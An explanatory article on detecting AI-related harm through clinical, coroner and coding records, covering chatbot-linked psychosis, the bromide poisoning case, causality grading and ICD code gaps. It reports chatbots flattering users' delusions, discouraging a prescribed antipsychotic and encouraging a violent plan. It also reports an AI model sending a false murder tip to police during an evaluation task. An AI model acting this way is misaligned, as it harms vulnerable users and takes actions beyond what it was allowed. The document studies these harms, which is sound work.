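# Passive surveillance of AI-related harm through clinical and administrative records

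## Passive surveillance, and what AI developers cannot see

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about disease, injury and death in order to act on it. Health departments use it to detect outbreaks, and drug regulators use it to detect side effects too rare to show up in a clinical trial. Passive surveillance relies on reports and records that arise anyway, such as a doctor's note or a call to a poison centre, whereas active surveillance involves searching systematically for cases in a defined population.

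Researchers have begun to use passive surveillance to study harm from artificial intelligence. People harmed by an AI system may appear in hospital records, coroners' files or insurance claims, which the company that built the system normally cannot access. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns chatbots and mental health, and little of it applies to other systems, such as software that reads X-rays or sorts job applicants.

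Passive and active surveillance differ mostly in who initiates contact. German, Lee and colleagues give an example from Vermont in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in 2001. The state's passive system relied on unsolicited reports of notifiable diseases, while under its active system a health department employee telephoned a random sample of medical practices every week to ask for reports. When Kentucky tried active surveillance for hepatitis A in 1983, it spent $3,764 on staff and $535 on telephone calls. It found nine cases that the passive system would have missed, at roughly $480 each, and prevented an estimated seven more by treating those patients' contacts.

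A regular query of linked health data is today's equivalent of the weekly phone call. A one-off search through notes that clinicians wrote for their own purposes is a borderline case, but it counts as passive because it still depends on what they happened to write down.

### Exposure, outcome and the arithmetic of rare cases

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. Following its advice, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, and was admitted to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. Epidemiologists would call his use of ChatGPT the exposure (contact with the suspected cause) and the poisoning the outcome (the harm). People can also be exposed to AI without using it, when a system's output or action affects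 them.

A count of outcomes means little without a denominator, the number of people exposed. Forty poisonings would be a disaster among a thousand users but might be no more than the background rate among a billion. Rough figures exist for chatbots. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of over 230 million people a week using ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. In a December 2025 survey cited in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. Neither figure shows how many of a particular hospital's patients use chatbots.

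Surveillance usually first produces a signal, which is a pattern that justifies investigation but does not establish cause. Three bromide poisonings in one city in one month would be a signal. Investigators would still have to find out whether the patients had all asked a chatbot or all bought the same supplement.

How far to trust a signal depends on how well the system distinguishes cases from non-cases. Suppose a group of hospitals has 10,000 psychiatric admissions in a year, and a chatbot contributed to 50 of them. A program searches the notes and flags 60 admissions.

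| | Chatbot contributed | Chatbot did not contribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,910 | 9,940 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system finds, is 20 of 50, or 40%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out, is 9,910 of 9,950, or 99.6%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged records that are true cases, is 20 of 60, or 33%.

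Two out of three flags are wrong, even with a specificity of 99.6%, because true cases are so rare. The program wrongly flags 0.4% of nearly 10,000 non-cases, which yields 40 false flags, twice the number of true cases it caught. If chatbots had contributed to 500 of the admissions instead of 50, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 84%.

In practice, nobody knows the 30 in the table. Staff can read the 60 flagged files, so positive predictive value is fairly easy to measure. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires outside information about the cases the system missed. German and colleagues point out that a system with low sensitivity can still track a trend as long as its sensitivity stays about the same. Heightened awareness can change sensitivity, and chatbots have been in the news a great deal. If doctors start asking about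 them, recorded cases will rise even when harm does not.

### What a developer sees

A developer holds its users' conversations with its product, their account data and any complaints they send. From these records, OpenAI could report that fewer than 2% of teenage users interact with ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to study what guidance people ask for. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic also let selected outside researchers write fixed questions that Claude answered about each conversation in a sample.

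The best-known numbers of this sort come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that, among users active in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently spoken of 800 million weekly users. That would mean about 560,000 people a week in the psychosis or mania group and 1.2 million in the suicidal planning or intent group.

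OpenAI counted people by what they typed, so these numbers do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. The detector might flag a novelist drafting a manic character, and it would miss a man in the middle of a manic episode who only wants help with a tax form. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which involves the same arithmetic as the table. The estimates also leave open whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since some people in any population this size will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week. The weekly figures cannot be added up to get a yearly total, because the same person may appear in more than one week.

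Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentages. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, reported more than a billion. Applying the 2025 percentages to a billion users would give 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but these numbers are uncertain because OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable.

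*Who's in Charge* (2026), Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them. According to Anthropic, a Claude model graded each conversation, and the researchers checked its grades against human ones. A conversation is graded "severe" if, for example, a user with vague symptoms suspects a rare disease and Claude confirms it without caveats. The study also found "actualized" reality distortion, meaning signs within the chat that the user had accepted the distorted picture, in 0.048% of conversations. The 0.076% figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because Anthropic's is a share of conversations, based on what passed between user and chatbot, while OpenAI's is a share of users, based on their apparent state of mind. Both figures rely only on the text of chats, and Futurism remarked of the Anthropic study that nobody knows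 how many of the cases led to harm in the real world.

A developer does not learn of a diagnosis, a hospital admission or a death unless somebody mentions it. Usually the conversation just stops, and the data on the developer's servers looks the same whether the user lost interest, switched to another company's chatbot, went into hospital or died. Someone who spends the morning on ChatGPT and the night on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, will look like a moderate user to both companies. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where, as DeVerna and colleagues note, only the user can see the conversations.

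The account holder is not always the patient. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026), which examined 15,555 health conversations from real users in four Global South countries, found that about 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria, 9% in Pakistan and 6% in Brazil were about a dependent. If a mother gets bad advice about her child, the advice is recorded in her account, while any resulting harm would be recorded in the child's medical file.

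Complaints can fill some of these gaps only when users notice something wrong. Someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot about a symptom may never connect a late diagnosis with that chat. User ratings could even mislead developers. Futurism reports that people in the Anthropic study rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Developers also have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

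Developers do learn of outcomes through the courts. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. But families sue only if they know about the chatbot and are willing to go to court, so these cases are not a representative sample of the harm.

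### What a hospital sees

Hospital staff, by contrast, know the diagnosis, the date of admission and often whether the patient died, but they rarely know about the patient's exposure to AI. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain the substitution. They could not retrieve the conversation, and concluded that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what ChatGPT had told him. If he had been too ill or too embarrassed to tell them about it, his file would describe a bromide poisoning of unknown origin.

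Sometimes clinicians cannot record an exposure because the patient has told no one about it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, so her therapist could not have recorded them.

Passive surveillance is easier for medicines because a prescription goes into the same file as the illness that follows it, so exposure and outcome are recorded together before anybody suspects a connection. Chatbot use leaves no such entry. Record linkage, which means joining records about the same person from different sources, could connect chat logs to hospital files, but the vendors who hold the logs have not offered them for that purpose. Reiter observes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (large language models, the technology behind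 chatbots) that usage data and user feedback go to the vendors, who treat them as commercially sensitive.

A clinical trial avoids this problem because researchers can observe both the chatbot conversations and what happens to the patients. Reiter found one trial with real patients, in which 100 people used a Google medical chatbot before an appointment while physicians monitored the sessions. The physicians didn't stop any sessions, and in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. This is reassuring, but if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial of 100 people would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such harm. Studying rare harm mostly depends on the records of very large populations, and Reiter thinks data from healthcare providers, such as a Danish search of psychiatric notes, are probably the best way to get a representative picture.

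### The records, and how to judge them

Four kinds of record could be used for passive surveillance. Health records, the notes and codes that clinicians keep on their patients, cover the most people, but a chatbot appears in them only if someone brought it up. In death investigations, coroners and medical examiners may search the dead person's phone and find the chatbot conversations themselves. Poison-centre and voluntary reports start with someone who already suspects a cause. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), for example, includes 185 first- and second-hand accounts and used a questionnaire that asked which platform the person had used. Insurance claims list the treatments or losses that people have asked an insurer to pay for, mostly as codes.

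Public health agencies have criteria for judging such sources. German and colleagues list nine attributes of a surveillance system, including sensitivity, and deal with its cost separately. Four criteria besides sensitivity matter particularly here.

Timeliness is how quickly information about an event reaches someone who can act on it. In one system for Shigella, a bowel infection, officials typically learned of a case 11 days after the first symptoms. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more. Delay matters for chatbots because the models change quickly. The October 2025 figures accompanied an update to a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had released on 15 August, about ten weeks earlier. An inquest that takes a year may well produce findings about a model that is no longer in use.

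The recorded cases may not be representative of all cases. DeVerna and colleagues argue that people with language barriers or no reliable access to care are among the most exposed to AI health advice, and that vulnerable groups are also seen less often in follow-up care, where a doctor might notice the harm.

Acceptability is the willingness of people and institutions to take part. Reiter suspects that some healthcare providers would hesitate to share their findings because they fear legal trouble or damage to their reputation.

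Passive methods cost less because somebody has already paid for the records. They are also less sensitive, as Kentucky's nine extra hepatitis cases suggest, and German and colleagues warn that positive predictive value may fall as sensitivity rises. A hospital that searched its notes for "phone" and "app" as well as "ChatGPT" would probably find a few more true cases, but its reviewers would have to read thousands of irrelevant notes, such as those about missed calls, to find them.

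## What counts as a case of AI-related harm

Counting cases requires a written rule for what a case is, which epidemiologists call a case definition. For measles, it can combine a rash, a fever and a laboratory test. A definition for AI-related harm has to rely much more on judgement, because no laboratory test detects harm from a chatbot and "ChatGPT" can appear in a medical note for reasons unrelated to harm.

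### From a mention to a contribution

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with psychosis (a loss of touch with reality), and a nurse writes that he keeps talking about ChatGPT. The note mentions AI, but it doesn't show that he has ever used ChatGPT. If the note also records his wife saying that he has talked to ChatGPT every night since March, it shows use. If she adds that he slept well and went to work as normal until May, the note shows that use preceded the harm. It still doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, which would require that without ChatGPT he would have stayed well, or fallen ill later or less severely.

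A hospital that counts every patient whose notes mention AI will get a very different number from one that counts only patients for whom AI contributed to harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related words, and two raters then sorted the patients with psychotic disorders by hand. Some patients' use was neutral, such as looking up recipes on ChatGPT. Of the 73 patients left after screening, the raters judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28. The raters read clinicians' notes, not the chats themselves.

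Heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of mania, because people in early mania sleep little and want to talk, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. "Use preceded the harm" should therefore mean that use began before the first symptoms or, in someone already ill, before a documented worsening.

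### Four roles for AI in psychosis

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed more precise terms in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, distinguishing four roles that a chatbot can have in a psychosis. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explained the roles in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. It is an amplifier if it makes existing symptoms worse. For example, a patient may be managing an established illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night. It is a co-author if it develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan. A chatbot is the object if the delusion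 is about the chatbot, such as a belief that it is sentient.

A chatbot has the object role when a delusion is about it, whether or not it caused the delusion. Torous imagines someone developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That person would probably still develop schizophrenia without the chatbot. The roles also overlap, since a chatbot can reinforce a delusion about itself.

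Whether a case counts as catalyst or amplifier depends on how the terms are defined. Torous requires a documented history of psychosis or delusions for an amplifier case, whereas Bergson and colleagues required only that symptoms already existed. Most of their 28 patients were in a first psychotic episode, yet the raters classed only three as catalyst cases, so some of their amplifier cases would not meet Torous's definition. Torous believes that true catalyst cases are very rare, and they are also hard to prove from press reports, which may leave out a family history of schizophrenia.

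A delusion about AI in someone who has never used it is a different kind of case. A man who believes that an AI in his skull controls his movements might have blamed a radio transmitter in 1955, and he would presumably have been just as ill. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, note that psychiatrists have long documented such delusions about radio, television and satellites. They reserve the term "AI-associated delusions" for false beliefs that a person builds up through sustained interaction with an AI system. Bergson and colleagues likewise put patients in a separate category if their delusions featured AI but their notes documented no chatbot use.

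That category is imperfect, because a patient with no documented use may have had a doctor who didn't ask. A case definition also has to specify which AI systems it covers, since chatbots aren't the only ones people encounter. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that social media platforms were choosing content to harass them. These patients may never have used a chatbot, but an algorithm was choosing what they saw.

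### Testing the definition on hard cases

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). He came to believe that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study it. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT replied that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed. He refused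 the drug, partly on the chatbot's advice. The hospital detained him under mental health law, and staff later wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan.

The evidence that ChatGPT contributed differs by outcome. Shah and Morrin call any contribution to the mania speculative and consider the drugs a more likely cause. The evidence is much stronger for the man's refusal of olanzapine, because he gave the chatbot's advice as a reason and his transcript contains that advice. It isn't conclusive, since people in a manic episode often refuse treatment anyway. A case definition should therefore require reviewers to name each outcome and judge it separately.

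The person harmed may not be the person who used the AI. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention reports of stalking and domestic abuse, and of a man who allegedly killed his mother and himself after a paranoid spiral that involved a chatbot. Augustin and colleagues draw on press reports of what appears to be the same case. When the mother got angry that her son had switched off a shared printer, the chatbot reportedly suggested that her response fitted someone "protecting a surveillance asset". Her medical file might well contain nothing about AI, but she still counts as exposed because the chatbot's output would have reached her through her son. Recording the harmed person and the user separately lets analysts count two deaths and one user.

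Patients can also be exposed to AI through a clinician's tool without knowing it. Suppose software that reads X-rays misses a tumour, and a radiologist who trusts the software misses it too. The patient's late diagnosis may be a case of AI-related harm, but a definition that required patients to have used AI themselves would exclude it. A reviewer would have to ask whether the radiologist would have spotted the tumour without the software, and whether the patient's record mentions the software.

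One event in 2026 left an administrative record but no known victim. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, where it was labelled as spam and had never reached an investigator.

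Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sending a sensitive form among several kinds of misbehaviour that the company says had minimal real-world impact. The form, a tip to the police, has no outcome, so it is not a case of harm and belongs on a separate list of near misses. If a detective had questioned an innocent person because of the tip, that person would have been a case. The usual positions of developer and record-keeper were also reversed, because Anthropic knew what its model had done, while the police held the record without realising that AI had written it. A search of the tips for the word "Claude" would probably have missed it.

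### How drug safety judges a single case

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because they have to decide whether a drug made a patient ill. By 2008 researchers had devised at least 34 methods for doing this. They have not agreed on the best one, but two are in frequent use.

The WHO-UMC system is named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses reports of side effects from around the world. An assessor reads the report and chooses a category. "Certain" requires plausible timing, no other disease or drug that could explain the event, a plausible response to stopping the drug, and a specific, recognised kind of event. Where necessary, it also requires that the event came back when the patient restarted the drug. "Probable" requires reasonable timing, a reasonable response to stopping the drug, and no likely alternative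 explanation. "Possible" requires only reasonable timing, even if another disease or drug could explain the event. The remaining categories are "unlikely" and two for reports that lack the information needed for a judgement.

The method that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 replaces overall judgement with ten questions. Each answer earns points, and "don't know" earns none.

| Question | Yes | No | Can it apply to a chatbot? |
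|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | Yes, once such reports exist |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | Yes, and chat logs carry dates |
| Did the patient improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | Yes, if nothing else changed |
| Did the event recur on restarting? | +2 | −1 | Yes, if nothing else changed |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | Yes |
| Did it recur with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No obvious equivalent |
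| Did tests find a toxic level in the body? | +1 | 0 | No |
| Did severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | Partly, using hours or messages |
| Did a similar exposure once cause a similar reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes |

A total of nine or more means "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful".

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman in California who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She recovered in hospital, went back to the chatbot after discharge, relapsed three months later and recovered again. This appears to be the sequence that a drug assessor looks for, but changes in her medication and a lack of sleep could also explain it. In hospital, her doctors had given her antipsychotics and paused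 methylphenidate, a stimulant she took for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Before the relapse, her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She had also slept too little before both episodes.

An assessor who took the sequence at face value would give ChatGPT two points for timing, one for improvement, two for recurrence and one for objective evidence, then subtract one for the other possible causes, for a total of five, or "probable". An assessor who gave no points for improvement or recurrence, because so much else had changed when she stopped and restarted, would reach a total of two, or "possible". Methylphenidate would score at least as high as ChatGPT, since she stopped and restarted it at much the same times.

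The chatbot had also changed, from GPT-4o when she started to GPT-5 by the time of the relapse. She found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Restarting a chatbot after an update is a weaker test, just as restarting a pill would be if the manufacturer had changed its formula.

The timing criterion from drug safety applies well to chatbot cases if someone can date both the first symptoms and the first chats. Improvement after stopping and recurrence after restarting apply only when little else changed, and a great deal changes at once in a psychiatric emergency. A break from the chatbot during an uneventful period before any treatment would be more informative. Neither the stopping test nor the restarting test is useful after a death. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose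 in *An Echo Chamber of One* that clinicians take a "technological history" that includes the platforms used, hours of use, any loss of sleep, and how the person responded to periods without the system.

The question of whether something else could explain the harm applies fully to AI cases, and it is usually the hardest to answer. Drug use, lost sleep, bereavement and a family history of mental illness are all common among people who become psychotic, whether or not they use chatbots.

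Chat transcripts provide a kind of evidence that drug assessors don't have. A reviewer can compare what the chatbot told someone with what the person then did, as with the London man and his olanzapine. Even a full transcript may mislead, though. Shah and Morrin saw no sign that the man had asked ChatGPT to be so supportive, but they acknowledge that he could have done so in another chat they did not have.

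### Whether "AI psychosis" is a condition of its own

Psychiatrists disagree about whether "AI psychosis" is a new condition. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that it isn't, because people with psychosis have long worked books, films, radio and television into their delusions, and chatbots are the latest material. They accept, however, that a chatbot carries a different risk because it answers back and tends to agree. Torous objects that people call a case "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved at all. He had expected a wave of such patients in his clinic but did not see one.

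Au Yeung and colleagues give arguments for and against a separate label for these cases. Existing diagnoses may already fit many of the patients, and clinicians could record chatbot use as they routinely record stresses that may have set off an episode. A separate label also implies a cause that nobody has established. On the other hand, the reported cases look unusual. They consist mostly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered speech, and the chatbot often helps build the delusion message by message. The closest older parallel is *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on another's delusion. A recognised name could also prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, much as official recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming.

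The California chat logs support the view that chatbots can play a larger role in delusions than television does. Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had facilitated the woman's first delusions and was more than their subject. Augustin and colleagues leave open whether this is a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one. Selection could also explain part of the apparent pattern, because journalists and doctors tend to write up the most striking cases. The argument for asking patients about chatbots is currently much stronger than the argument for a new diagnosis.

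The two views lead to different counts. If AI psychosis is a distinct condition, a case is a patient who meets its diagnostic criteria, and health agencies can count new cases as they do for other diseases. Experts would first have to agree on the criteria, and Au Yeung and colleagues suggest a formal consensus process that includes people who have had such episodes. The count would leave out other harms, such as mania without psychosis or an eating disorder that a chatbot made worse.

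If psychosis involving chatbots is an old pattern with new content, agencies should count psychoses as they always have and note AI use as a possible factor, as they might note cannabis use. The number of cases involving chatbots could then rise without any rise in psychosis overall. Suppose a city has 500 first episodes of psychosis a year, and one year 40 of them involve a chatbot. If the total is still 500, chatbots may have replaced television as a theme, although they could have made some of those illnesses worse. If the total has risen to 540, something may have added cases. Recording the exposure and the outcome separately lets analysts count cases either way, so surveillance can start before psychiatrists settle whether the pattern is new.

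### A graded definition

The definition below combines the ideas above. No health agency has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on real records. It uses grades from drug safety but loosens one requirement. In the scheme given in *Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa*, an event is "definitely related" to a drug only if it came back when the patient took the drug again. Few doctors would ask a recovering patient to use a chatbot again as a test, so the definition allows for other evidence instead.

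A record has to meet three conditions to enter the count at all:

- An identifiable person suffered a named outcome, or a documented worsening of an existing illness.
- At least one account indicates that the output or action of a specified kind of AI system affected that person, through their own use, someone else's use or a professional's tool.
- The exposure came before the outcome or the worsening.

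Reviewers then grade the contribution.

| Grade | Further requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | AI could plausibly have contributed, but other causes may explain the outcome just as well | The London man's mania |
| Probable | The original output survives and fits the harm, and a contribution is more likely than not | The London man's refusal of olanzapine |
| Confirmed | The output also predates the harm, separate evidence shows that someone acted on it, and reviewers have ruled out other sufficient causes | None of the cases described so far |

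The Philadelphia tip does not meet the first condition, and a delusion about AI in someone with no exposure to it does not meet the second. The man's bromide poisoning is only a possible case, because his doctors never saw the conversation. A dated chat recommending bromide for his food, together with a receipt for bromide from the following week, could have made it a confirmed case.

Agencies should publish the grades separately, so that readers can choose between higher sensitivity and fewer false cases. They should also expect grades to change as transcripts emerge, for instance in court. A single case of any grade is rarely enough to identify a signal, which typically takes more than one report, according to UMC's *Clinical assessment*.

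Reviewers will disagree about some records however carefully the rules are worded. At Vanderbilt, the raters agreed on 86% of judgements about the kind of AI interaction and 83% of those about its role, and a colleague settled the disagreements. These raters worked at one hospital and used the same categories. Reviewers at different hospitals, with different styles of note-taking, would probably agree less often.

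## Why diagnostic codes do not record AI

No diagnostic code appears to name an AI system, so researchers cannot use these codes to count harm from AI the way they count broken hips and heart attacks. Diagnostic codes are short labels that hospitals attach to each visit for billing and statistics. A health agency applying a case definition to a whole country would probably start with them, because it could not read every patient's file and a computer can count codes in minutes.

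### How a visit becomes codes

Most countries use a version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. The latest edition, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022, but US hospitals still use ICD-10-CM, an American adaptation of the previous edition. Two federal agencies set the rules for using it: the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of CDC, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the country's main public health insurance programmes.

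Under CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), coding starts with the doctor's notes. A coder, who usually hasn't met the patient, looks up each diagnosis in an alphabetical index, checks it against the full list and picks the most specific code that the notes support. The coder has to accept the doctor's statement that a patient has a condition, whatever criteria the doctor used. If the summary of a hospital stay calls a diagnosis "probable" or "suspected", the coder records it as though the doctor were sure.

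A coder can add secondary codes, called external cause codes, to record how an injury or poisoning happened. Suppose a woman breaks her wrist falling from a ladder while clearing her gutters. The main code is for the fracture. The coder can use external cause codes to record that she accidentally fell from a ladder at home while doing outdoor maintenance. Hospitals can often leave these codes out. Some states and insurers require them, but CMS and NCHS confirm that there is no national requirement.

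### Mechanism, intent and the missing adviser

External cause codes mostly describe a mechanism, such as a fall or a fire, and an intent, such as accident, self-harm or assault. CDC sorts the codes by these two dimensions. For example, CDC's *Modifications made to the 2014 Proposed ICD-10-CM external cause-of-injury matrix* (2025) places a driver hurt in a collision off the public road under "unintentional" and a motor vehicle category. ICD-11 also separates external causes by intent and mechanism. It adds extension codes, which a coder attaches to a main code to give details such as the object or substance involved.

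The mechanism is whatever physically harmed the person, and the intent is what the person (or an attacker) meant to happen. A chatbot's advice fits neither because it comes earlier, when someone is deciding what to do. This gap long predates AI. Today, a man who poisoned himself on ChatGPT's advice would get the same codes as a man who did so on a pamphlet's advice in 1925, if his case were coded now.

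The nearest match in ICD-10-CM seems to be a group of three activity codes for computers and electronic devices. Vero Scribe's *Y93 ICD-10-CM Code* lists this group alongside those for playing musical instruments and riding roller coasters. One of the three codes is for hand-held devices such as phones. RapidClaims' *Y93.C2 Activity, hand held interactive electronic device* links it to diagnoses that include soft tissue disorders from overuse and accidents on skateboards and similar conveyances, which shows that the code is meant for physical harm from overusing a device or being distracted by one.

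ICD-10-CM also has codes for medical devices involved in harm, but they name broad types, such as radiological devices. If a coder used one for a tumour that X-ray software had missed, the code would not show that software, let alone AI, was involved. ICD-11's extension codes could record this detail more easily, but none appears to name AI either.

### Coding the bromide case

The case of the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide is a useful test because his doctors found out that he had used ChatGPT and wrote it down. The fullest account is Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*.

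A man came to an emergency department with no psychiatric history, saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements. His blood test showed far too much chloride because the hospital's test reads large amounts of bromide as chloride. The doctors suspected bromide after consulting poison control specialists. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. As he improved over a three-week stay, he explained that he had bought the bromide online and used it for three months as a personal experiment.

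The codes that the hospital used are not public. A coder following the October 2026 rules might choose these:

| What the doctors found | Plausible code | What the code means |
|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | T42.6X1A | Accidental poisoning by other antiepileptic and sedative-hypnotic drugs |
| Psychosis caused by bromide | F19.959 | Psychotic disorder induced by another psychoactive substance |
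| Low phosphate | E83.39 | Other disorders of phosphorus metabolism |
| Vitamin C deficiency | E54 | Ascorbic acid deficiency |
| Vitamin B12 and folate deficiencies | E53.8 | Deficiency of other specified B vitamins |
| Extremely restrictive diet | Z72.4 | Inappropriate diet and eating habits |

Nothing in the right-hand column identifies bromide or suggests that a chatbot was involved. An analyst with only these codes would see a man with a poor diet who had accidentally taken too much of a sedative or an epilepsy drug. KODE Health's *bromide* page puts potassium bromide under the first code in the table, presumably because doctors once prescribed bromides as sedatives and for epilepsy. The same code covers accidental overdoses of gabapentin, a common modern epilepsy drug. Another coder might treat sodium bromide as an industrial chemical and choose T57.8X1A, for toxic effects of other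 inorganic substances, so two identical cases could end up in different chapters of a national report on poisonings.

External cause codes would not help. CMS and NCHS do not require one for a poisoning, because the poisoning code already includes the substance and the intent. They also rule out activity codes for poisonings, including the one for hand-held devices. That code would have been wrong for this man anyway, because he was eating when the harm happened, and activity codes describe what the patient was doing at that time.

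The codes can also miss AI when a patient stops taking a medicine. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia who had been stable on an antipsychotic. He asked ChatGPT for routine advice on home safety, came to read its generic answers as personal warnings, stopped his medication and relapsed. ICD-10-CM has codes for patients who deliberately take less of a medicine than prescribed, but the only reasons they offer are financial hardship and "other reason". A chatbot's influence would be coded as "other reason", as would side effects or a decision not to chase a forgotten refill.

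Even a code for chatbot advice would have recorded only that a chatbot was involved in the bromide case, without settling what happened. Without the man's conversation log, Eichenberger and her co-authors could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable, though he may have phrased his question differently. He had read that bromide could replace chloride, which the doctors thought was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

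### Making a new code

Anyone can propose a new diagnosis code in the United States. A committee from NCHS and CMS discusses proposals at public online meetings, usually in March and September. The agencies decide later, after the public has had a chance to comment in writing, according to CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee* page. CDC's meeting schedule lists proposals from the March 2026 meeting as candidates to take effect in October 2026 or October 2027, and AHIMA (2026), the American association for health information professionals, also mentions April 2027. A new code therefore takes effect roughly six to eighteen months after the meeting, and proposals can be due three months before the meeting.

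AI has no diagnostic code because it lacks a sponsor with a workable definition. The system has plenty of room for new codes, and HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* counts 190 new billable ones in the October 2026 release alone. CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Virtual Meeting Tentative Agenda* (2026) for September includes the adverse effects of kratom (a plant-based drug) and electric shock drowning, but neither it nor the March agenda has an entry for "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot".

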